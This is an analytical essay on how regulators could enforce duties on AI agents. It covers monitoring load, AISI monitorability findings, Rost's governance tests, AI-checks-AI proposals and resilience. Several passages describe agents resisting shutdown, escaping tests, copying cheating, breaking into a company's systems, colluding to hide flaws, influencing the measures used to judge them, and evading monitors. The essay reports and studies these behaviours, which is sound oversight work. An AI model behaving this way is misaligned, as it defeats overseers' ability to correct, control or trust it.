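Many of the bodies that understand agents best have no such power. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), for example, acknowledged in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that progress had outpaced several of the practices people use to oversee the most advanced systems, but said it was not seeking to mandate requirements for developers.

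Legal power may not be enough either. Kolt describes three ways to enforce duties on a human agent, such as an employee or broker: ending the relationship, imposing a legal penalty, or damaging the agent's reputation. AI agents do not by default value money, freedom or reputation, so fines and disgrace may not deter them. A developer could train them to value these things, but an agent that valued money would have a conflict of interest with its user, and one that valued its freedom would have a reason to resist being switched off.

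The remaining option is to shut the agent down. Kolt notes that this may cause heavy losses where the stakes are high, and that some agents may be able to resist. An agent can also create other agents to help it, and an enforcer may have to find and stop those too. According to *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026), AI is becoming integral to the core functioning of American critical infrastructure faster than anyone can safeguard against the risks. If an enforcer switched off an agent running part of a power grid to prevent a blackout, the shutdown might cause one.

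Conversely, enforcers may have the power to stop agents but be unable to see what they are doing. After agents escaped from tests in the summer of 2026, AI companies moved quickly to tighten their security. In response, Verma (2026) argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that nobody can contain what they can't see, and that the ability to detect a loss of control has not kept pace with the agents' capabilities.

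### Too fast to follow and too strange to judge

People have always had trouble checking the experts they hire, because they lack the experts' knowledge. Kolt thinks AI agents make this worse. Their speed and scale make them hard to monitor, and some of their tasks, such as making business decisions for an online shop, are hard to evaluate even afterwards. They may also act so unintuitively that an observer doesn't recognise the danger. Kolt quotes three other legal scholars on the circularity of asking humans to supervise systems "designed to improve on human performance".

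The number of actions alone can overwhelm a careful inspector. If a company's agents take a million actions a day and an automatic monitor wrongly flags one harmless action in every thousand, people would have to review about 1,000 false alarms a day. If each reviewer can check 50 a day, the enforcer would need 20 reviewers for the false alarms alone. Three enforcers with separate monitors would need about 60 in total, if the monitors raise false alarms about different actions. Letting the monitors halt actions automatically would save the reviewers' time but would stop about 3,000 harmless actions a day. Requiring all three monitors to agree would eliminate nearly all the false alarms but would let through any breach that even one of them missed.

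AISI's tests of models before their release provide the best recent evidence on whether monitoring is getting harder. AISI defines monitorability as how well people can tell, from an AI system's actions, outputs and other evidence, what it is doing and whether it is working as intended (*Technical primer*, 2026). That evidence includes the text in which an agent reasons about its next step. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make agents monitorable are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

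In May, AISI warned that oversight might deteriorate, in a report based partly on interviews with 25 experts. The December results give some evidence that this is happening, but they show a trend in the conditions for monitoring and don't measure the share of breaches that enforcers now miss.

The trend threatens divided enforcement because it affects every enforcer at once. The May report, which AISI introduced in *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, distinguished auditing a model before release from monitoring it in use and investigating incidents afterwards. A government could give these jobs to three agencies with separate staff, funding and political leadership. But if agents stopped revealing their intentions in their written reasoning, all three would lose the same source of evidence.

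### Governing what nobody can understand

*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) argues that the difficulty is more fundamental than a lack of tools. Its central claim is that theories of government have always assumed that those who govern and those they govern have roughly equal understanding. Citizens may know less than a judge or a banker, but they have the same kind of mind and can follow the reasoning with enough effort. Theorists never had to state this assumption because it always held.

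Rost makes the assumption testable by setting out six conditions that an AI system with authority over people would have to meet. He first applies each condition to an existing institution, where the gap in understanding is bounded, and then applies all six to a hypothetical superintelligent governor, where the gap is radical.

| Dimension | What it requires | Existing institution | Rost's verdict on the superintelligent governor |
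|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | People can assess the grounds of its authority | A program that predicts reoffending for judges | Fails, and needs new theory |
| Accountability | It explains itself and faces consequences | Central banks | Fails, but technical progress might help |
| Corrigibility | People can correct it or shut it down | Roman dictators | Unsolved, but technical progress might help |
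| Non-domination | People can contest its decisions, so it has no power to interfere with them at will | The European Commission | Fails, and needs new theory |
| Subsidiarity | It acts only where lower levels of government can't, and its remit stays limited | National parliaments' objections to draft EU laws | Fails, but better design might help |
| Institutional resilience | The rest of government survives its failure | Financial regulation after 2008 | Fails, but better design might help |

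The existing institutions work because their overseers can still judge them. Legislators know less about money than a central banker, but staff economists can help them see whether inflation is on target, and they can question the bank's leaders and replace them. These checks are separate, so a secretive bank may still have to answer to a committee. In 458 BC Rome gave Cincinnatus a dictator's powers, and he resigned after sixteen days, when the crisis was over. Rost attributes the success of such appointments partly to a society that could watch a dictator and punish him for staying too long.

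In 2016 Wisconsin's supreme court let judges use COMPAS, a program that estimates a defendant's risk of reoffending, even though its maker kept its workings secret. The court required a warning about the program's limits but couldn't force the company to disclose how it worked. Rost calls this problem opacity, and better tools or laws could solve it. He distinguishes it from incomprehensibility, where people have full access to a system's reasoning and still can't follow it.

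Rost's superintelligent governor is about the most favourable case he could have chosen. It has a narrow job, such as checking compliance with a treaty, and it genuinely tries to do what human institutions have asked. Those institutions can override or dissolve it and must periodically renew its mandate. Rost still finds that legitimacy, accountability and non-domination fail together if overseers can no longer judge the governor for themselves. People have to understand its reasons for it to be legitimate, evaluate its performance to hold it accountable, and be able to contest its decisions to avoid domination.

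People could judge the governor by its results, as they judge a doctor whose methods they can't follow, but this only partly solves the problem. Rost takes the idea seriously but sees a regress in it. People need some measure of good results, and a superintelligent system may understand better than anyone else whether that measure captures what they care about. The system could also learn to influence the measure.

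Dividing authority lets an inspectorate, a court and a legislature check one another's honesty, but each still has to work out what the evidence means. If none of them can, the court will not be able to tell a bribed inspector's report from an honest mistake.

Rost thinks institutional design can still fix two of the failures. The first is that a superintelligent governor's remit might grow, because legislators keep handing it more work, because a crisis leads it to exceed its powers, or because its remit was never clearly defined. Legal limits enforced by an independent reviewer could slow this growth. The second is the danger of relying on a single system, which could be addressed by having several systems check one another. In his conclusion, he suggests that any workable proposal would need such mutual checks and would have to limit the AI to areas where people can judge outcomes.

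Mutual checks would make it less likely that one faulty system brings everything down, but they would not by themselves give people back the power to contest decisions. If system A restrains system B for reasons nobody can follow, people depend on the pair just as they would have depended on B. Rost's financial example also doesn't clearly favour more division. He blames the 2008 crisis partly on fragmented national supervision, then describes the same arrangements as centralised and without backups, though both defects may have been present.

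In Rost's hypothetical case an AI governs people, whereas an enforcer usually polices AI. Rost says the pattern of joint failure applies wherever the gap between a system and its overseers widens faster than tools for interpreting the system improve. This seems right for accountability. The other two matter less for an agent that books flights, because it claims no authority over anybody. They matter again if enforcers hand their work to AI systems, which then decide what companies and people may do.

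### Is the argument circular?

One could object that Rost built his conclusion into his premises. He took his tests from theories that require people to understand and contest authority, then applied them to something he had defined as far beyond human understanding.

He replies first that the tests give mixed results for existing institutions, and that rigged tests would have failed them all. This shows that the tests can distinguish between human institutions, but not that any superintelligent system could pass. In every one of those cases, the overseers could understand the people they oversaw. The tests might be impossible to pass when overseers lack that understanding.

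Rost's other reply is better. He accepts that the theories have these commitments and asks, for each failure, whether the fault lies with the AI or with the theory. He therefore concludes only that if people can't follow the reasoning of those in authority, existing theories can't tell us what would make that authority legitimate. This conclusion depends heavily on its condition, which Rost expects to hold for a superintelligent system because he thinks the system would lose its advantage if it could reason only in ways people can follow.

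A mathematician can often check a proof that she would never have found. If an agent's advantage lies mainly in finding answers, and people or simple tools can check them, the capability gap does less damage than Rost expects. He concedes that his verdict on legitimacy would change substantially if the problem turned out to be opacity after all. Two of his results survive the objection. A single system is a single point of failure even if everyone understands it, and a successful one will still attract more work.

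### AI systems that check other AI systems

Other AI systems might be able to keep up with agents that people can't. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) and *Applying Superintelligence Without Collusion* (2022), the engineer Eric Drexler challenged a common assumption that several superintelligent systems would inevitably cooperate against people and in effect act as one. He proposed using many systems for separate tasks. One might draft a plan, others might look for flaws in it or estimate its effects, and people would decide what to do.

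Drexler thought that designers could make collusion between AI systems difficult by giving them different training, knowledge and roles, and by stopping them from communicating freely or carrying memories between tasks. A system that hid a flaw would then have to rely on every other critic to hide it too, without any prior agreement.

The science-fiction writer David Brin relies more on rivalry. He argued in *Give Every AI a Soul—or Else* (2023) that people have restrained powerful humans by setting them against each other under rules, as in courts, markets and science. For example, someone threatened by a clever lawyer hires another. Brin would reward AI systems for exposing the misconduct of others. He would also give each system a lasting, verifiable identity, so that others could hold it responsible and refuse to deal with systems that had none. This is Madison's idea of setting ambition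 against ambition, but someone would have to design the AI systems' ambition.

The two proposals pull against each other. Brin's rivals need lasting identities and reputations, but systems that meet repeatedly can also learn to protect one another. Let c be what two systems each gain from one round of mutual silence, and R the reward for exposing the other, which ends the arrangement. If they will never meet again, any R above c is enough. If after each round there is a 0.9 chance of another, silence is worth

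c + 0.9c + 0.81c + … = 10c,

so the reward has to be more than ten times as large. Drexler's systems without memories avoid this problem, but they can't build up reputations. An enforcer might combine the two by keeping lasting records on the agents it polices and using a fresh checker for each inspection.

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes it as already typical for one frontier agent to monitor another by reviewing its actions and written reasoning. These monitors can block an action before it does harm, which partly answers Kolt's point that monitoring prevents nothing. Kolt calls using agents to monitor agents promising but potentially perilous, because the monitors are open to the same risks as the agents they watch. If people trust this monitoring and rely on agents more, a failure could also do wider and longer-lasting damage.

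Checkers can fail together without conspiring. Language models from different companies often make the same mistakes, and Vaid's agents copied cheating from one another without agreeing to. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) reports that developers often build their monitors from their own internal models. It proposes that independent evaluators work inside the company and test whether its monitors would catch an agent that tried to evade them. These evaluators would see far more than an outsider, but they may come to adopt the developer's outlook after working alongside its staff every day.

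Somebody also has to decide which system is right when two AI systems disagree. This is manageable when one of them can point to something people can verify, such as one unauthorised payment among 10,000 legitimate ones. Finding the payment may take superhuman patience, but anyone can then check it. The decision is much harder when the harm comes from thousands of actions that each look innocent, and the two systems give opposite explanations of the actions' combined effect. A human judge may then side with the more persuasive system.

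### Limiting the damage from what nobody catches

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) favour a broad set of defences, of which making AI systems behave well is only one. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and highly capable models to stay widely available, so they don't think society can rely on controlling the models. They call resilience, the ability to withstand harm and recover from it, the most neglected defence and want to make it central.

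Limiting the harm from each missed breach becomes more valuable as detection gets worse. If the share of breaches that enforcers catch falls from 60 to 30 per cent, the share they miss rises from 40 to 70 per cent, and the damage from missed breaches rises by 75 per cent. Better backups and security would offset this increase if they cut the harm from each missed breach by about 43 per cent.

Kapoor and colleagues also argue that the pace of social change depends more on how fast people and organisations adapt than on what AI can do. They think existing institutions provide stability but need serious reform. They criticise both people who expect superintelligence to remove every obstacle and those who treat present institutions as fixed and want technology to fit around them. Someone in the second group might note only that clinical trials will delay new drugs, whereas Kapoor and colleagues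 would ask how to make the trials faster.

If companies take years to give agents important work, enforcement agencies have years to learn how to supervise those agents. But slow adoption doesn't protect people from agents that can harm them without being adopted, such as the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face. The same organisational slowness that delays the use of AI will also delay the agencies' own reforms.

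Kapoor and colleagues see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily verified results and its performance on open-ended tasks. In their first tests of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers firmly rejected the papers that leading agents produced. If the gap lasts, agents will be furthest ahead of people in work whose results people can check. But checking results only partly helps an enforcer, because it won't reveal whether an agent reached a correct result by forbidden means.

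Resilience can't undo irreversible harm, and a company may spend too little on it when strangers would bear most of the loss. Enforcers would therefore still have to set requirements and check that companies meet them, but they can do this even when the agents are more capable than they are. An inspector who doesn't understand how a hospital's AI agents reason can tell the hospital to switch them off for a day and see whether patients still get the right medicines. This test needs no expensive laboratory, so a small local inspectorate could run it about as well as a national one.
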